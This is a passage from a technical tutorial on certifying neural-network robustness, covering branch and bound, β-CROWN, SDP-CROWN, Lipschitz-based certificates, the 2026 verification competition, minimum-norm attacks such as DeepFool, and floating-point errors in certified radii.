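- If h_2 is on, f = h_1 − 2(x_1 − x_2) + 1. With slope 1 for h_1, this is at least −x_1 + 3x_2, whose minimum over the ball is 9 − 4ε.

Both bounds are positive for every ε below 2.25, so the certificate now equals the true distance.

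Branch and bound repeats this idea. The verifier computes a bound for each case, drops the cases where the bound is positive and splits the others again. If it finds an input with the wrong decision, it stops and reports that input. Once a case fixes every unit as on or off, the network is affine on that case and a linear program decides it exactly. The procedure therefore always finishes in principle, but k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases.

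Ordinary backward substitution can't use the condition that a split adds. In the case where h_2 is on, only inputs with x_1 ≥ x_2 count, but the final minimum is taken over the whole ball. β-CROWN includes the condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. If the case requires a unit's pre-activation z to be at least zero, β-CROWN subtracts βz from the affine lower bound. This can't raise the bound at inputs in the case, so it stays sound. Inputs outside the case have negative z, so a positive β raises the bound there. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes.

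An alternative is to split the input box into smaller boxes, which have fewer undecided units and tighter linear relaxations. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing the feature to split. One picks the feature with the widest range, u_i − l_i. The other picks the feature with the largest |a_i|(u_i − l_i), which is how much that feature can move the affine bound. Splitting the input suits control systems with a handful of inputs, but splitting on units is usually more practical for an image with thousands of pixels.

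In a typical run, Li and colleagues first search for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then try a single pass of bound propagation, and turn to branch and bound only if both are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The task in 3-SAT is to find true/false values that satisfy a set of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

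Represent each variable by an input x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For each clause, add up the three terms, using x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one, and call the sum t. The unit max(0, 1 − t) outputs 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true. To penalise values between 0 and 1, use two more units per variable:

max(0, x_i) − max(0, 2x_i − 1)

On [0, 1] this equals x_i when x_i is at most 1/2 and 1 − x_i otherwise, so it is zero only when x_i is 0 or 1. The score is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

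The inputs fill an l_∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every feature is 0.5. A program that could always determine whether the score reaches zero in that ball would therefore solve 3-SAT, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

The worst case is a poor guide to typical cases. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consisted of 100 random 3-SAT problems with 2 to 100 variables, turned into ReLU networks in much this way. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

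### Why the bounds loosen for l_2 balls

In the l_2 norm, the finishing step is still exact, with ||a||_2 as the dual norm, but the lines make the certificate looser. Each unit's lines hold for every value in that unit's range, so together they cover a box containing every combination of those values. This box includes points outside the l_2 ball, because the coordinates of a point in the ball can't all reach their extremes at once. As Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN*, the smallest box around an l_2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n ρ from the centre.

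They illustrate the loss with the function −max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2) on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both coordinates range from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 1)/2, and the function is at least

−(x_1 + x_2)/2 − 1

The identity max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2 gives a better constant. By this identity, the function equals −(x_1 + x_2)/2 − (|x_1| + |x_2|)/2. On the disc, |x_1| + |x_2| is at most √2 by Hölder's inequality with a vector of ones, so the constant can rise from −1 to −√2/2 ≈ −0.71. This improves the final lower bound from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the exact minimum.

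With n coordinates instead of two, the constant improves from −n/2 to −√n/2, a factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues prove a general version for a single ReLU layer and a ball of radius ρ centred at zero. Let g⁻ be the vector of negative weights in the affine lower bound. Ordinary relaxation gives the constant −ρ||g⁻||_1, while their method gives −ρ||g⁻||_2, the best possible constant for those weights. The ratio of the two norms is at most √n, so the constant can improve by at most that factor. For other centres and deeper networks, they report measurements but do not prove a corresponding theorem.

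SDP-CROWN derives the constant from semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices that can represent how pairs of units vary together. Full semidefinite methods use about n² parameters for a layer of n units, and their running time grows roughly with n³. SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer to α-CROWN, and the bound is sound for any non-negative value of that parameter.

The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method proved to be correctly classified throughout an l_2 ball. Attacks give an upper bound on this share. The last column uses a cruder method that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants.

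| Network | l_2 radius | Upper limit | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 36% | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, "CNN-C" | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

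The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 units. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it, and β-CROWN took 289. Networks of this size have too many undecided units for branch and bound to make up for loose linear bounds.

The exception is the fully connected MNIST network, where branch and bound did slightly better than SDP-CROWN but took 302 seconds per image instead of 2.5. A full semidefinite method certified 53% of the images, almost the upper limit, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for every other network in the comparison.

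Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which favors the method in the last column. It is still striking that a product of layer constants, computed in about a second for the whole network, beat α-CROWN on all four.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Each task consists of a network, a property such as robustness in a given ball, and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for proving the property or for finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100.

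In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. The top three also led the smaller extended track, with 600, 574 and 478 points. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines several known techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound.

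The next table covers benchmarks based on image classifiers. Each entry gives the number of properties proved, then the number refuted. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branch and bound.

| Benchmark | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 127, 33 | 125, 33 | 88, 31 | 104, 33 | 0, 33 |
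| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 139, 38 | 139, 39 | 75, 35 | 100, 36 | 0, 35 |
| networks trained for certification | 60 | 27, 11 | 22, 11 | 6, 10 | 16, 4 | 0, 11 |
| fully connected networks ("CORA") | 180 | 25, 127 | 25, 127 | 24, 126 | 24, 127 | 21, 126 |
| vision transformers | 200 | 123, 0 | 111, 0 | 70, 0 | 63, 0 | – |

SuperSimple got zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet partly because those benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could certify. On the fully connected networks, which had no such filter, it proved 21 of the 25 properties that the best programs proved. Size alone doesn't make a task infeasible either, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

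On the vision transformers, a program called ACT proved all 200 properties and scored higher than α,β-CROWN. But the competition doesn't check proofs. It counts a claim of robustness as correct unless another program produces a valid counterexample, and none did. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks and one of α,β-CROWN's. They hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

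The networks trained for certification give the clearest picture of the remaining difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report a larger test of all six, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994. For a CIFAR-10 network and a wider version of it, the results at an l_∞ radius of 2/255 were:

| Network | Accuracy on original images | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
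|---|---|---|---|
| standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy. But an image on which the verifier ran out of time may still be robust, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one. It therefore remains unknown which network is more robust, even with the competition's best verifier and more than 16 minutes per image.

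## Certifying from a bound on the gradient

The weights of a linear classifier are the gradient of its score, because each weight is the rate at which the score changes with one feature. The gradient of a nonlinear score varies from input to input. If its norm has a known upper bound around x, dividing the score by that bound gives a certified radius. This method applies to any score with a bounded gradient, because it doesn't need to follow each unit through the network as linear relaxations do.

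### The guarantee and its proof

Hein and Andriushchenko proved the guarantee for smooth classifiers. Let g be the score gap between the predicted class and one rival, and let ∇g be its gradient. Move from x to x + δ in a straight line. At the point x + tδ, the gap changes at the rate ∇g(x + tδ)·δ, so the total change is an integral:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt

Hölder's inequality applies at every point of the line:

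∇g(x + tδ)·δ ≥ −||∇g(x + tδ)||_q ||δ||_p

Now choose a radius R, and let L(R) be the largest value of ||∇g||_q in the l_p ball of radius R around x. If ||δ||_p ≤ R, the whole line lies in this ball, and therefore

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L(R) ||δ||_p

The right side is positive when ||δ||_p is below g(x)/L(R), so this rival can't overtake the predicted class within a radius of

min(R, g(x)/L(R))

With several classes, the certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

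The minimum includes R because a longer perturbation could leave the ball, and L(R) bounds the gradient only inside it. Increasing R raises this limit, but a larger ball may contain steeper points, which would lower g(x)/L(R). The best R is where the two quantities cross, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search.

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the gap is w_c − w_j everywhere. L(R) is then the same for every R, so we can make R as large as we like, and the guarantee becomes the exact distance g_j/||w_c − w_j||_q. For a nonlinear classifier, the guarantee is usually smaller than the true distance. It would be exact only if, all along the path of some δ, the gradient had its largest norm and δ met the equality conditions of Hölder's inequality.

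### What changes for ReLU networks

The proof assumes a continuous gradient, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant inside each linear region, jumps between regions and doesn't exist on the boundaries. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses one-sided derivatives to extend the guarantee to these networks.

The integral still works because g is continuous and piecewise linear along the path from x to x + δ. The slope of each piece is ∇g·δ, where ∇g is the gradient in the region that the piece crosses. If the path runs along the boundary between two regions, the affine functions on the two sides agree there, so either gradient gives the right slope. L(R) is therefore the largest gradient norm among the linear regions that overlap the ball. *LipBaB* (2021), a method for computing this maximum exactly, also ignores the points where the gradient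 doesn't exist.

Software can compute the wrong slope at those points. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that sets the derivative of max(0, z) to 0 at z = 0 returns a slope of 0 at x = 0. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) discusses this failure and gives a condition on the weights that rules it out.

The running network f = h_1 − 2h_2 + 1 has four linear regions. For l_∞ perturbations, the relevant gradient norm is l_1:

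| Units on | Gradient of f | l_1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| both | (−1, 3) | 4 |
| only h_1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| only h_2 | (−2, 2) | 4 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

At (1.5, 1.4), both units are on and f = 2.7. The gradient norm is 4 at this input and no larger anywhere else, so L(R) = 4 for every R. The certified radius is therefore 2.7/4 = 0.675, which is the true distance, whereas the input's own linear region gave a radius of only 0.05.

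At (0, 3), where f = 3, the certificate depends on R. Only h_1 is on, and h_2 can't switch on until the l_∞ perturbation exceeds 1.5. For R up to 1.5, the largest gradient norm in the ball is 2, which gives 3/2 = 1.5. Any larger ball includes a region where the norm is 4, which lowers the result to 3/4 = 0.75. The best certificate is therefore 1.5, and the true distance is 2.25.

The input (1, 1.2) has a score of 2.2 and a certified radius of 2.2/4 = 0.55, although the true distance is 0.65. The minimal perturbation raises x_1 and lowers x_2 by the same amount. Over the first 0.1 of this path, only h_1 is on and the score doesn't change. It then falls by 4 per unit, so it needs another 0.55 to reach zero. The certified radius is smaller than the true distance because it is calculated as if the score fell by 4 per unit from the start.

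### Local and global bounds

L(R) is a local bound, since it covers only one ball. A global bound covers every input. A Lipschitz constant of g is a number L for which

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L ||δ||_p

for every x and δ. Once someone has computed it, certifying an input takes one forward pass and one division. Finding the smallest such number for a neural network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so most methods settle for an upper bound.

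The usual upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. If one function's output changes by at most K_1 per unit change in its input, and the next function's by at most K_2, then the output of their composition changes by at most K_1K_2 per unit change in the input. In a layer that maps z to Wz + b, each output changes by the dot product of a row of W with the change in z. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most the row's l_1 norm times the largest change in any coordinate of z. The layer's norm for l_∞ changes is therefore the largest l_1 norm among the rows of W. For l_2 changes, it is the largest singular value of W.

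An activation function multiplies the bound by its steepest slope, which is 1 for the ReLU. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier work also used 1 for the sigmoid, whose steepest slope is only 1/4. The resulting bound is sound, but each sigmoid layer adds an unnecessary factor of 4.

In the running network, the rows of the first layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output weights (1, −2) have l_1 norm 3. The product is 6, and at (1.5, 1.4) it certifies a radius of 2.7/6 = 0.45. The smallest valid constant is 4. The product is larger because it is computed as if h_1 could fall and h_2 could rise at their maximum rates at once. This is impossible, because the first requires both features to decrease and the second requires x_1 to increase.

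| Input | Product of layer norms | Smallest global constant | Local bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1.5, 1.4) | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.367 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| (0, 3) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the guarantees from local and global bounds for l_2 perturbations on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. The local bound uses Hölder's inequality to limit each unit's pre-activation, and therefore its slope, within a given ball. The global bound, the product of the layer norms, allows every slope to be 1. On average, the global guarantee was 0.69 times the local one for MNIST digits with ordinary training, and 0.13 times, or about an eighth, for CIFAR-10 photographs with dropout, which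 switches off random units during training.

They argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large areas and changes sharply between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant depends only on the sharp transitions, which may be far from x. They conclude that global bounds would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. This is fair for networks trained without regard to the bound, but later researchers made global bounds useful by designing networks around them.

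### Why CLEVER gives an estimate

A tight upper bound on the gradient is hard to compute for a large network trained in the ordinary way, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples. Their method, CLEVER, draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, computes the gradient norm at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches can follow only three types of distribution. CLEVER fits the reverse Weibull distribution, the type with a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses that limit as its estimate of L(R).

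This method works on networks of any size, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the gradient norm, and the fitted value can be too low. The radius is then too large, and the error can't be detected from the calculation. On the image classifier Inception-v3, the l_2 score exceeded the size of a successful attack for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the attack's target class. On two other large classifiers, this happened for at most 4%. For an MNIST network with capped ReLU units, even the average score was too high. With the least likely class as the target, it was 3.31, while the attack's average perturbation size was only 2.35.

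*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that CLEVER's error can be unlimited. If each input to any fragile network is first rounded to 255 levels, the decisions hardly change, but the output becomes flat between the levels, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

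CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz constant, which the rounding function lacks because it has jumps. Replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp gives the function a Lipschitz constant. Narrower ramps make the network steeper but also make a random sample less likely to land on one. Attacks that follow the gradient fail on such a network for the same reason, so CLEVER shares a weakness with the attacks it was meant to improve on.

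### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Most such networks use the l_2 norm and layers with a constant of 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1. For a network F with one output per class, the gap between two classes is u·F(x), where u has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, so ||u||_q = 2^(1/q). If F has Lipschitz constant L with the l_p norm for both inputs and outputs, Hölder's inequality implies that a perturbation δ changes the gap by at most 2^(1/q) L||δ||_p. The certified radius is the smallest gap between the predicted class and any other, divided by 2^(1/q) L, which is √2 when p = 2 and L = 1.

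Capping the layer norms isn't enough, because a product of 1 is loose if the layers shrink most changes. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the l_2 length of every vector. They also replace the ReLU, which discards all changes to negative values, with activations such as MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal:

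- A penalty on ||WᵀW − I||² during training pushes W towards orthogonality, but W rarely gets there exactly, so the constant isn't strictly guaranteed.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every θ.
- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

Some designs instead divide each matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the radius. Gram iteration approaches the true value from above, so stopping early does not overstate the radius.

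The network must also learn large score gaps, or the radii it certifies will be correct but close to zero. One loss function for this is max(0, √2 ε − gap), where the gap is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once the network certifies the training input at radius ε. The size of the gap means little without the constant. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a gap of 10.2 but changes its decision within an l_2 distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34.

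Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) get the strongest results for this approach with *LipNeXt*. They keep the matrices orthogonal with small multiplicative updates, each needing only a few matrix products. They also replace convolutions, the sliding filters common in image networks, with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions. They chose shifts because they prove that a single-channel filter, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves l_2 length only if it shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. The largest version of LipNeXt has about two billion parameters.

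The table compares it with BRONet, the network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

| Dataset | l_2 radius | BRONet, certified accuracy | LipNeXt, certified accuracy | LipNeXt, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
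| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | 22.4% | 41.0% |

All of these networks except the ImageNet versions of LipNeXt were also trained on artificial images from a generative model. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. The table includes no transformers because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so their gradient has no global bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

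These l_2 certificates give much weaker guarantees against l_∞ perturbations. With 3,072 features, an l_2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an l_∞ radius of only 1.95/255. Without artificial training images, BRONet certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at that l_2 radius, while the best l_∞ method in the same paper certifies 62.7% at an l_∞ radius of 2/255. BRONet still classified 68.8% correctly under l_∞ attacks of radius 2/255, so its l_2 certificate may leave much of its l_∞ robustness unproved.

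### Corners in the decision boundary

The certified radii in the table are small relative to the data. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes that Risse and colleagues found would allow an l_2 radius of about 1.8, compared with 108/255 ≈ 0.42. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) identifies one possible cause, which remains even when the Lipschitz constant is exact.

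A certificate of this kind accepts an input at radius ε when the score gap is at least εL, so the edge of the accepted set is a contour of the gap. In a piecewise-linear network, these contours consist of flat pieces, but the points at l_2 distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary can form a curved arc. When they do, the flat pieces can't match the arc, so some robust inputs are not certified.

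The certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary, as it is for the score max(x_1, x_2). This score is negative only when both features are negative, so its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. Its gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its Lipschitz constant is 1. At (a, a) with a > 0, the certified radius is a, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance √2 a. A local bound on the gradient doesn't increase the radius, because the gradient norm is 1 everywhere.

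With d features, the true distance from (a, …, a) is √d a, while the certificate is still a. No point inside the cube where every feature lies between 0 and ε gets a certificate at radius ε, although only the points within ε of the origin are not robust at that radius. Those points make up 79% of the cube for two features and about 0.25% for ten.

Leino's theorem shows that, for some decision boundaries, no piecewise-linear network with the same boundary makes the certificate exact at every input. The argument requires the norm's balls to have curved surfaces, so it applies to l_2 but not to l_1 or l_∞, whose balls have flat faces.

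However, Leino also proves that global bounds can give exact certificates for any decision boundary if the score can be any function with a finite Lipschitz constant. One such score is the distance to the boundary, with a sign for the class. In the example, we can replace max(x_1, x_2) with √(x_1² + x_2²) where both features are positive. The decisions stay the same, the constant is still 1, and the certificate at (a, a) becomes √2 a. This result also answers Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global bounds, because a robust classifier doesn't need sharp transitions. Brau and colleagues use the name "signed distance classifiers" for networks designed to approximate this signed distance.

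The theorem also does not apply to exact verifiers, which can take exponential time, or to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The averaging smooths out corners, but the guarantee is then statistical. Brau and colleagues note that the standard radius for randomized smoothing is also a score gap divided by a Lipschitz constant, after a transformation of the class probabilities. The constant depends only on the amount of noise.

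A piecewise-linear network can also approximate the arc with many short pieces, but this takes more units. Leino tested this on artificial data around a right-angled corner. Two hidden units are enough to represent an ideal boundary, but a trained network needed 200 to certify nearly all the points. Training rounds the contours only where the training inputs require it, so a new input near another corner may be robust but get no certificate.

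It is unclear how much of the shortfall on real images comes from corners. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, as we would expect from Leino's argument. But accuracy on the original images also rose, from 40.5% to 51.7%, so the larger network may just be a better classifier. LipNeXt also isn't fully piecewise linear. Its activation takes absolute values, which keeps the contours flat, but its final pooling layer computes l_2 norms, which can curve them.

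## Checking that a computed radius is right

The radius a program computes can differ from the one the proof guarantees. The program may use the wrong norm or weights, and even a correct program has rounding error. Linear classifiers are the easiest to check because the formula gives a perturbation as well as a radius.

### Testing a linear classifier

Adding the computed δ to x should bring the classifier's score to zero, and adding 1.01δ instead should reverse the decision. It's best to start from the raw features and use the deployed code, so that the test covers the preprocessing too. With several classes, the predicted class and one rival should tie at x + δ, and no third class should score higher.

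This test shows only that the radius isn't too small. In the example with weights (4, −2, 1) and score 3, the l_2 solution (−4/7, 2/7, −1/7) brings the score to zero, and its l_∞ norm is 4/7. A program that reported 4/7 as the l_∞ radius would therefore pass, although the true radius is 3/7.

A radius r is too large if the lowest score in the ball is negative. On an l_∞ or l_1 ball, a linear function is lowest at a corner. For l_∞, that corner moves every feature by r against the sign of its weight. With r = 4/7 the score there is 3 − 7 × 4/7 = −1, so the reported radius is too large. For l_1, each corner changes a single feature by r. With r = 0.75, the lowest scores from changing each of the three features are 0, 1.5 and 2.25. The minimum is exactly 0, so 0.75 is correct. An l_2 ball has no corners, but one can check that the perturbation δ is a multiple of w.

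Rescaling gives two more tests. Multiplying w and b by ten should leave the radius unchanged. Expressing every feature in units a tenth as large, with the weights adjusted to match, should multiply the radius by ten.

### Common errors

| Error | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| l_∞ radius computed with the l_∞ norm of w | 3/4 instead of 3/7 | a perturbation well inside the radius flips the decision |
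| l_1 radius computed with the l_1 norm of w | 3/7 instead of 3/4 | no perturbation of that size reaches the boundary |
| norm taken in standardised units | 2.31 instead of 0.429 | the radius is larger than the features' whole range |
| only the runner-up class checked | 1 instead of 0.5 | a smaller perturbation leads to a third class |
| clipped perturbation called minimal | (−0.5, 0.286, −0.143) | the score is 0.29 instead of zero |
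| sampled gradient bound called a certificate | CLEVER | the radius changes with the random seed, and some attacks succeed inside it |
| layer norm from unfinished power iteration | – | the radius shrinks when the iteration runs longer |

The first two errors come from using the wrong conjugate exponent. They don't affect the radius at p = 2, where the conjugate exponent is also 2, so code that handles several norms needs a test at p = 1 or p = ∞.

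Errors in units often show up as impossible values. Jin and colleagues report an l_2 radius of 333.6 for a handwritten digit. A reader who assumed pixel values between 0 and 1 would see that this is too large, because two 784-pixel images on that scale are at most √784 = 28 apart. Their pixels run from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives a radius of 1.31 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Attacks on networks

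For a network, the practical check is to compare the certified radius with the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack finds. If the attack's perturbation is smaller, the certificate is wrong. Otherwise the true distance lies between the two numbers.

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly until the network's decision changes. At each step, it replaces the network with a linear approximation near the current point, using the gradient of the score as w, and takes the smallest step that reaches the approximation's boundary. With several classes, it moves toward the rival class whose approximate boundary is nearest. The steps often end on the boundary, so the attack finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

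At x = (0.6, 0.5), both units of the running network f = h_1 − 2h_2 + 1 are on, f is 0.9 and the gradient is (−1, 3). DeepFool's first l_2 step leads to (0.69, 0.23), where h_1 is off and f is 0.08 instead of zero. The gradient there is (−2, 2), and the second step reaches the boundary at (0.71, 0.21). The total perturbation, (0.11, −0.29), has length 0.310. The nearest boundary point is the corner at (0.75, 0.25), which is only 0.292 away, so DeepFool's radius is about 6% too large even before it adds the final 2% overshoot.

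The second step is the shortest route from (0.69, 0.23), but it ignores where the search started. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Croce and Hein corrects this by projecting both the current point and the original input onto the approximate boundary and moving to a weighted average of the two projections. The original input's projection gets more weight when the current point is far from the boundary, up to a cap. Each time the attack crosses the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input before continuing. It also solves the box-constrained problem exactly at each step, whereas DeepFool projects and then clips.

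In the example, the original input projects to (0.8, 0.3) in the second step and gets a weight of 1/11. The new point is (0.718, 0.218), at distance 0.306. Two more rounds reduce this to 0.298 and 0.293. (These figures leave out a small overshoot and count a point on the boundary as crossed.)

Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. A linear approximation describes the network only near the current point, and the closest piece of the boundary may be in a region that the search never visits. An attack can also fail to find any perturbation that flips the classification. At (0, 3), the first l_∞ step of DeepFool leads to (−1.5, 1.5), where both hidden units are off. The score there is 1 and the gradient is zero, so DeepFool cannot take another step, although the boundary is only 2.25 from the starting point.

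Different attacks can give very different estimates of the same network's robustness. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's l_2 norm. The fast gradient sign method's perturbations averaged 4.7%, about 25 times as much, at the smallest step size that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, warn that many attacks are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together, so it helps to run several that work differently. Their attack uses the linear formula, which divides the score gap by the dual norm of the gap's gradient, only for its early estimates of the distance. They also list robust networks whose measured accuracy fell as attacks improved. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10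 network under l_∞ perturbations of 8/255 fell from a claimed 62.5% to 59.5%.

### How far off a good attack can be

Measuring an attack's error requires the exact distance to the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues had this distance for the 12,596 traffic signs whose nearest decision boundary lay in the same linear region as the sign. They compared these l_2 distances with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, then considered state of the art, which trades off the size of the perturbation against the confidence of the misclassification.

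The attack's perturbation was at least 10% too large on 2,330 images (18.5% of the images) and at least 20% too large on 1,145. The largest relative difference was 235%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, and computing the exact distances and lower bounds took 1,701 seconds.

These cases should have been easy, since applying the distance formula once finds the minimal perturbation for each image. The attack did well on most of them, so it may still be a reasonable guide to a network's average robustness, but it's a poor basis for a claim about any particular image.

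### Violations caused by rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. Jin and colleagues tested whether this rounding can invalidate the radius |s|/||w||_2, which is exact in real arithmetic. They drew weights, biases and inputs at random, computed the radius in ordinary floating point, and searched within that radius for an input with the opposite decision.

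They succeeded for over half of the random classifiers once there were enough features. Rounding is about as likely to raise the radius as to lower it, and a raised radius makes a violation possible. They also trained linear support vector machines on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits and found violations for 44 of them. The highest rate was 23.24% of the images, for 1s and 5s.

These figures also rely on a floating-point measurement of the perturbation's size, which adds a second source of error. When Jin and colleagues required the true size to be within the reported radius, the rates fell to about 5% for random classifiers and at most 0.16% for the support vector machines.

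The violations are usually tiny. For the digit with a radius of 333.6087764918925, a perturbation of size 333.6087764918924 flipped the decision. An error in the 13th decimal place rarely matters in practice, but it makes the guarantee false.

Neural network verifiers can also certify a radius that is too large. Jin and colleagues found perturbations that flipped a network's decision, then ran a verifier on each original image with the radius set to exactly the size of the perturbation. A mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinary network with 100 hidden units, and β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a much smaller network.

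### Why subtracting a small constant is not enough

The rounding error depends on the number of features and on the size of the numbers, so no single constant can be subtracted from the computed radius to make it safe for every classifier and input.

Single precision, a common floating-point format, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. For a classifier with weights (−1, −1, 1), bias 2 and input (2²⁴, 1, 2²⁴), the true score is 1 and the true l_∞ radius is 1/3. A program that adds the terms from left to right, and the bias last, rounds −2²⁴ − 1 to −2²⁴, so it computes a score of 2 and a radius of 2/3. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 leaves about 0.57, which is still far too large.

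The error grows with larger numbers. If the input is (2³⁰, 64, 2³⁰) and the bias is 128, the true radius is 21.3 but the computed one is 42.7. Jin and colleagues construct a classifier for which the radius error reaches about 1,000. Shrinking the radius by a small percentage doesn't help either, because both computed radii here are double the true ones.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. Every operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them.

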